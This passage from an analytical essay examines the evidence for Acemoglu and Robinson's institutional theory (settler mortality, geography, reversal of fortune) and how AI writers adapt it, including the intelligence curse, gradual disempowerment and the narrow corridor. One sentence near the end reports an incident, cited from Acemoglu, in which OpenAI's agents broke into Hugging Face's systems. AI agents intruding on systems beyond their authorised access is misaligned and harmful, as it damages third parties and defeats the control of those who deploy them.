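This second test is also flawed, because only three countries got new scores. The new scoring is much more generous, so Spain now starts well above the Netherlands, and part of that gap comes from the change of scorer. A fair rerun would score all 24 countries by the same standard. Still, the new scores show how much the original result depended on a few judgements based on an encyclopedia.

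Acemoglu and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They acknowledged that recent historians thought earlier scholars had exaggerated Spanish absolutism, but insisted that the Spanish Crown could create trade monopolies and raise taxes in ways that the Tudors and Stuarts could not. The evidence on tax refusals counts against the claim about taxes but not the one about monopolies. *The Rise of Europe* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson 2002), the working-paper version of the article, had singled out limits on the monarchy's control of overseas trade. That condition is narrower than general constraint on the executive and fits the merchants-and-Crown mechanism better, but nobody in this exchange has measured it across countries.

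*Why Nations Fail* treats the institutional differences between England, France and Spain in 1588 as very small. Each had a fairly absolutist monarch contending with an assembly. The 2005 article, by contrast, describes Spain and Portugal as "highly absolutist". If its low scores for Spain and Portugal are correct, the countries already differed greatly and drift has little left to explain. The book's argument is compatible with most of what Henriques and Palma found. It requires some small existing difference that Atlantic trade could magnify, and control of overseas trade is the best candidate.

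Even that may have begun as a difference in the shock itself, as with the plague, rather than in institutions. Spain conquered lands rich in silver, which gave its kings an income that did not depend on parliament. England found no silver and had to rely on privateers and colonists.

Of the statistical studies discussed here, the 2005 test comes closest to testing the juncture theory's central claim, that initial institutions determine who profits from a shock. It does not measure drift. The original scores put England one point above Spain in both 1400 and 1500, while the new scores put them level at both dates. Neither set shows the two countries diverging before the Atlantic opened, though a seven-point scale scored once a century would probably miss small changes.

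### Settler mortality

The theory also requires that institutions affect prosperity, because otherwise their divergence would not explain why some countries are rich. The best-known evidence for this is an earlier article by the same three economists, *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001). Rich countries have better institutions, but wealth may lead to better institutions, or something else may cause both. The economists therefore looked for an instrument, meaning something that had affected institutions long ago and had no other connection with income today. They used the death rate of Europeans in the colonies.

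The argument runs as follows:

1. Where malaria and yellow fever killed most newcomers, few Europeans settled.
2. Where few settled, colonisers set up extractive institutions, as in the Congo. Where many settled, as in Australia and North America, they demanded the rights they had at home.
3. These institutions outlasted independence.
4. Differences in institutions that can be traced to settler deaths are therefore not a result of present wealth, and if they go with differences in income, institutions are the likely cause.

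"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" studied 64 former colonies. It first used death rates to predict how safe property was from seizure by the government in 1985–1995, on a scale from 0 to 10, and then used the predicted values to explain income in 1995. Death rates accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the safety of property. A simple comparison of countries links one extra point on the scale to about 70 per cent more income. The estimate based on the predicted values is that one extra point makes a country about two and a half times as rich.

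This study concerns the later part of the juncture theory, in which new rules persist and make societies richer or poorer. It treats colonisation as the shock but leaves out of the calculation the institutions that the colonised societies already had. It therefore cannot show that small initial differences mattered, and its findings would still hold if those differences had not mattered.

The economist David Albouy challenged the death rates in 2012. Only 28 of the 64 countries had a rate from within the country. The authors had assigned rates to the other 36 from places they judged to have similar diseases. Most of the figures came from nineteenth-century soldiers, some in barracks and some on campaign, and those on campaign died of disease at much higher rates. When Albouy corrected for these problems, the link between mortality and institutions became too weak to support the conclusion.

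Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied in the same journal that Albouy had dropped about 60 per cent of the countries without good reason and that his result then depended heavily on one outlier, Gambia. He had also classed Hong Kong's rate as a peacetime one, although it came from a field force. When they capped all death rates at 250 per 1,000 a year, so that epidemics could not drive the result, their original finding held. However, capping the rates does not test whether those borrowed from neighbouring countries are right.

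The argument revived in August 2026, when *The Economist* published an article calling Acemoglu "oddly unconvincing". According to the economics blogger Mindel (2026), in *Extraordinary Machine*, the article criticised his work on institutions for weak data and imprecise theory. It noted that even the Nobel committee's 2024 report had called the mortality data "sometimes sketchy". Acemoglu replied that Albouy had needed to drop half the sample.

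Mindel takes Acemoglu's side in the wider debate but thinks the critics are right about the mortality data. She cites a re-analysis by Joe Francis, in which the result holds without Africa but not without the three or four rich settler countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia. The 2001 article reported that leaving these countries out made no difference. If Francis is right, the 2001 study mostly shows that a few British settler colonies became rich, and they had much in common besides secure property rights. Edward Glaeser and colleagues argued in 2004 that settlers brought, above all, their education.

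Francis also objects that the method treats each colony as a separate experiment, a problem that better data on death rates would not solve. The colonies belonged to one trading system, and the slave trade that supplied plantations in the Americas damaged institutions in Africa.

### Geography

The diseases that killed settlers may also make countries poor today. Jeffrey Sachs, an economist who has long argued that climate and disease hold back tropical countries, made this point with John McArthur in 2001. They found that institutions and health both matter for income. If malaria still keeps people from working and children from learning, then settler mortality is linked to present income through disease as well as institutions, and the estimated effect of institutions wrongly includes the effect of disease. Jared Diamond, who wrote *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, argued more broadly in his 2012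 review of *Why Nations Fail* that tropical diseases, poor soils and a lack of access to the sea make countries poorer whatever their institutions, and that good institutions tend to arise where farming and states have a long history.

The 2001 article responded to the objection about disease by noting that local adults had largely acquired immunity, and that British soldiers in India died at seven to ten times the rate of Indian soldiers. This weakens the objection, but malaria still kills many African children, who have not yet acquired immunity.

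A second article by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, *Reversal of Fortune* (2002), provides stronger evidence against the geographic explanation. Among former colonies, the places that were most urban and densely settled in 1500, such as Mexico, Peru and India, are now mostly poorer than places that were thinly settled then, such as Canada and Australia. Climate and coastlines did not change over that period, so a fixed geographic advantage cannot explain the reversal. The authors argue that it happened because Europeans took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour where there were many people to exploit, and settled where there were few.

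*Reversal of Fortune* compares the same places over time, although most of the population changed in Canada and Australia. Areendam Chanda, Justin Cook and Louis Putterman found in 2014 that the reversal disappears if one follows populations instead of territories, because the descendants of societies that were advanced in 1500 are still richer on average. This poses a problem for a purely geographical theory as well as for *Reversal of Fortune*. Settlers brought laws, skills and trading connections together, so data on where they went cannot easily separate their effects.

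## How writers on AI use the framework

Writers on AI use Acemoglu and Robinson's ideas even though economists and historians still dispute the evidence for them. Some borrow the terms "inclusive" and "extractive", and others the idea that ordinary people gain power when rulers need them. A few treat advanced AI as a shock whose effects will depend on the institutions already in place.

### Can a company be extractive?

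In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue that generative AI firms "often operate as extractive institutions". They mean that investors gain while workers whose skills overlap with AI lose income and bargaining power. They cite research that found 21 per cent fewer advertisements for writing and coding work after ChatGPT appeared, and 17 per cent fewer for image work after image generators did. They also accuse AI companies of lobbying for favourable rules and training on copyrighted work without paying. They propose collective licences to pay the creators.

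In *Why Nations Fail*, though, institutions are a society's rules, and companies operate under them. A company can make a few people very rich without being extractive. The book compares Bill Gates with Carlos Slim. Gates made his fortune in a market that rivals could enter, and the US government still took Microsoft to court in 1998 over its monopoly. Slim got rich largely by buying Mexico's state telephone monopoly and keeping competitors out.

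By this standard, the lobbying and the unpaid use of creative work are relevant evidence, because they concern who writes the rules and whose property the law protects. The missing job advertisements are not relevant, because losing work to a cheaper machine is creative destruction, which Acemoglu and Robinson think lasting growth requires. The label would fit better if an AI company governed people itself, as Rhodes's British South Africa Company did in the territory it seized, but none does today.

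Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, compares inclusive and extractive AI institutions as part of a theory of how companies should govern AI agents, which make their own decisions alongside employees. He wants internal rules that make both employees and AI agents serve the organisation, and takes several from Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage shared resources, such as penalties that rise with repeated offences. But a well-run company can still harm people outside it, just as cooperation among members of a price-fixing cartel harms customers. Companies also differ from states because employees can resign or sue in a court the company does not control, whereas people living under an extractive state often cannot leave or turn to an independent court.

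Some citations are looser still. Lahlou (2025), in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, cites *Why Nations Fail* when asking how much inequality is permissible if AI concentrates wealth, which is a moral question outside the scope of the book's theory of growth.

### Rulers who no longer need workers

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. A state that relies on its citizens' productivity for revenue has reason to build schools, run fair courts and let people start businesses. Citizens who prosper under these policies can demand more.

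If AI did nearly all work better and more cheaply than people can, tax revenue would come from AI companies and the firms that use their systems. Educating a child would no longer bring the state any return, and people without wages would have little to bargain with. Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer citizens and worse governments than more diversified economies. They cite articles by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson in support, along with many studies of oil states.

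Drago and Laine think the curse will be taking hold if governments elsewhere come to depend on revenue from AI companies about as much as Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil. Oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's government revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. By comparison, all corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion with a broader argument. In Lahlou's summary, small advances in AI could remove people's influence without a sudden takeover, by replacing their labour and thinking throughout society. Hazra and colleagues use the paper's distinction between direct control, through voting and buying, and the indirect influence people have because social systems need them to take part. Officials have this indirect influence when they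 refuse an illegal order, and it would be lost if their office were automated.

The closest parallel in Acemoglu and Robinson's own work is an earlier book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In that book, elites extend the vote when the poor can credibly threaten revolution, because nobody would believe a promise of better treatment later. The poor gain power through the threat of revolt rather than the value of their labor.

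The oil states of Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Neither ruler depended on his people's labour for revenue. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose research Drago and Laine quote, attribute Oman's welfare state to the threat of revolt. If they are right, rulers who do not need workers may still provide for them out of fear.

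Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who makes concessions under threat can later withdraw them, and that AI would make revolt much harder. Surveillance could detect nearly every serious threat, and autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. They cite the shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole infantries, and power then spread and economic inequality fell. AI weapons might reverse that change. The prediction for autocracies therefore depends on military and police technology at least as much as on jobs, but the essays contain far less evidence about that technology.

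### AI as a critical juncture

*The Intelligence Curse* uses Norway as its main example of a country that escaped the resource curse through good government. Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not.

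This is the central claim of the juncture theory, with oil as the shock and democracy as the initial institution. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* at the online forum LessWrong objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways to show that institutions made the difference. That is a good objection to comparing these two countries, but it has less force against Masi and Ricciuti's comparison of many countries, although countries that were democratic before finding oil were probably also richer.

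Other writers start from Acemoglu and Robinson's later book, *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which liberty survives only in a "corridor" where the power of the state and of society stay in balance. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier apply this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work. They see two ways AGI could push a society out of the corridor. A government could use AGI to watch and control its citizens, becoming a "despotic Leviathan", or private groups with AGI could become so capable that the state loses its authority, leaving an "absent Leviathan".

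The corridor model suits AI better than the simpler division between inclusive and extractive institutions, because it accounts for how one technology can endanger free societies in opposite ways. In *The Narrow Corridor*'s version of the juncture argument, the pressure of war strengthened European states, but it made Prussia more despotic, while Switzerland, where local communities were strong, moved towards liberty. Forecasting AI's effects this way would require knowing where each country stands today and how far AI will push it, and nobody can yet measure either with much confidence.

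Harré draws a more modest lesson from the same economists, that early decisions about regulation, design and how companies use AI may have lasting effects on who benefits. This is path dependence, the idea that early choices constrain later ones, and it would hold even if countries began with identical institutions.

None of these arguments depends on institutional drift. Harré comes closest to the concept's biological origins by comparing a company's routines to genes, but he models selection. He uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to divide changes in average performance into a part due to competition between groups and a part due to competition within them. Drift in *Why Nations Fail* is divergence that happens without any such pressure. Drago and Laine write of "our drift towards liberal democracy", but they mean a movement that many countries shared and that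 economic incentives encouraged.

Writers on AI may leave out drift because it explains how differences arose before a shock, and they mostly care about what comes after one. Political scientists use the word differently, to mean that a rule stays the same while its effects change, and that sense looks more useful here. For example, the United States pays for Social Security pensions mainly through a tax on wages. If AI moved income from wages to profits, the pension system would lose revenue even if Congress left the law unchanged.

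### Acemoglu's view and his critics

Acemoglu thinks AI need not make workers unnecessary. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Simon Johnson argue that new technology raises wages only under certain conditions. British workers gained little from the first decades of the Industrial Revolution. Their pay rose later, when new industries created new kinds of work and workers had gained some political power. Acemoglu and Johnson think the people who direct technology choose how much it replaces or helps workers, and often get their way by persuading others that their plans serve everyone. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, the economist Joshua Gans considers the book's most important contribution to be its case that political institutions decide who gets power and wealth, but he thinks its conclusions about AI are wrong.

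Acemoglu's *Nobel Lecture* (2025) combines his work on institutions and his work on technology in one framework. It maps the ways a society could distribute resources, either with the technology it has or by choosing a different one. Institutions affect both how people divide the gains from a technology and which technologies they build. The plague in *Why Nations Fail* came from outside the societies it hit, whereas in this framework a society's existing institutions help determine what kind of AI it gets.

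His practical advice follows from this. Acemoglu (2026), in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To*, called for a shift from excessive automation to "pro-worker AI". He told Fortune (2026) in June that such AI would let workers do new things, instead of only speeding up what they already did. He also thinks most research exaggerates AI's effect on productivity because it studies easy, well-defined tasks. That criticism weakens as AI systems take on longer and messier work. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, reported that by July Acemoglu thought AI would probably displace 10 per cent of jobs within a decade.

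Harré complained in 2025 that Acemoglu treated AI as a factor of production and neglected AI systems that act on their own. Acemoglu has since written about such systems, and in one article for Social Europe he blames the way laboratories train models for an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

*What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, Acemoglu's 2026 book, bears more directly on the theory of institutions. He told Fortune (2026) in August that shared prosperity was the "main promise" that held liberal democracy together, and that this bargain broke down during the move to a postindustrial economy. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, he holds the educated elite and liberalism's own establishment responsible. This account is less reassuring than the virtuous circle,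 because in it inclusive institutions weakened from within, before AI had replaced many workers.

Richard Hanania, a political commentator, traces Acemoglu's views on AI to what he sees as the mistaken thesis of *Why Nations Fail*. In *Contra Acemoglu on Political Economy and AI*, Hanania (2026) summarises that thesis as the claim that political rights lead to economic opportunity, which leads to prosperity. He thinks someone who believes this will predictably reach misguided conclusions about AI and labour unions. *The Economist*'s August article had also attacked Acemoglu's work on AI and his research on institutions.

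Hanania is right that Acemoglu's views on AI are connected to the book's theory of growth, as the Nobel lecture shows. If broad political power does little to make countries rich, Acemoglu has less reason to expect that giving workers more say over AI would bring prosperity. But the fear that people will lose power when nobody needs their work does not depend on that theory, because autocrats could neglect citizens they do not need whether or not democracy makes countries richer.

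Some AI researchers have anticipated the criticism that they rely too heavily on Acemoglu and Robinson. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that developers should not train AI to reflect whatever values prevail locally, because those values can be adaptations to extractive institutions. In surveys in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten people said that getting a job through personal connections was common. An AI model that gave fluent advice on using connections this way would help sustain the system.

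Kazeev and Phan acknowledge the rival explanations of poverty, including Jeffrey Sachs's emphasis on geography and the historian Joel Mokyr's emphasis on ideas. They reply that their argument requires only that values and circumstances reinforce each other, whatever started the process. The reply works, but it means that Acemoglu and Robinson's account of how institutions diverge contributes little to their case, because they could have made the same argument about a country that geography had made poor.

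### Comparing AI with the plague and Atlantic trade

The Black Death made labour scarce, whereas AI may make it less necessary. Scarcity freed peasants in Western Europe, including England, but preceded tighter serfdom in Eastern Europe, so it had no single effect for AI to reverse. Eastern serfs and slaves in Barbados did extremely valuable work for their lords and owners, but this gave them little power because they had nowhere better to go and could not easily resist.

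In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of forced labour, automation could make coercion easier by leaving workers with worse alternatives, but also less worthwhile by reducing the value of their effort. If AI could do everything, nobody would gain by forcing people to work. The danger would then be neglect, as in Equatorial Guinea, more than a new serfdom. If AI could do most things but not all, people with the remaining skills might be in the position of the surviving tenants at Eynsham Abbey.

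The economic data do not yet settle whether workers are losing ground. The share of US national income that goes to employees as pay and benefits has fallen since about 2000, which fits the fear that they are, but the fall began long before generative AI. The measure also leaves out most self-employed people's earnings, and it can fall while wages rise, if profits rise faster. Most importantly, it does not measure whether employers or governments could manage without workers.

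In the 2005 account, Atlantic trade limited the English Crown's power because the profits went to many merchants outside the royal circle. AI profits also go mainly to private companies, but a handful of firms that sell to the government and depend on its permits may prefer a private bargain with it to general limits on its power. Whether AI profits help limit the state's power would therefore depend more on how many firms receive them, and how independent those firms are from the state, than on private ownership.

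The merchants' trade that helped to constrain kings in England also sustained slavery in the Caribbean. Hazra and colleagues worry that poorer countries will depend on AI that rich countries own and regulate. Even if AI strengthened inclusive institutions in the countries that build it, its effects elsewhere could be very different.

A defender of *Why Nations Fail* could say that established democracies are likely to cope with AI because inclusive institutions tend to preserve themselves, as Norway's did despite its oil. Retired people also show that political influence can outlast economic usefulness, since democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who no longer work but still vote.

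But in the book's account, these institutions survive because many groups have power of their own. The jurors who acquitted John Huntridge were landowners. Norwegians still work, and most of their government's revenue comes from sources other than oil. Pensioners depend on a large working population that expects to retire. None of these cases shows how much votes can achieve when most voters have no economic leverage. Drago and Laine accept that institutions have a lot of inertia but expect incentives to prevail in the long run. They may be right, but they cannot say how long that will take, and a democracy that held out for several decades would have time to give its citizens part ownership of AI.

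Two historical episodes can show that the same shock can have different political effects in different places, and they suggest what to examine in the case of AI, such as workers' alternatives and the distribution of profits. They cannot be used to estimate the odds of each outcome, because Acemoglu and Robinson chose them to illustrate the theory and neither involved a technology that could replace most human work. Oil states are a closer match, and there are enough of them for statistical comparison. But they sell their oil to countries where people still work for a living, so they cannot show what would happen if human labour lost its value everywhere at once.
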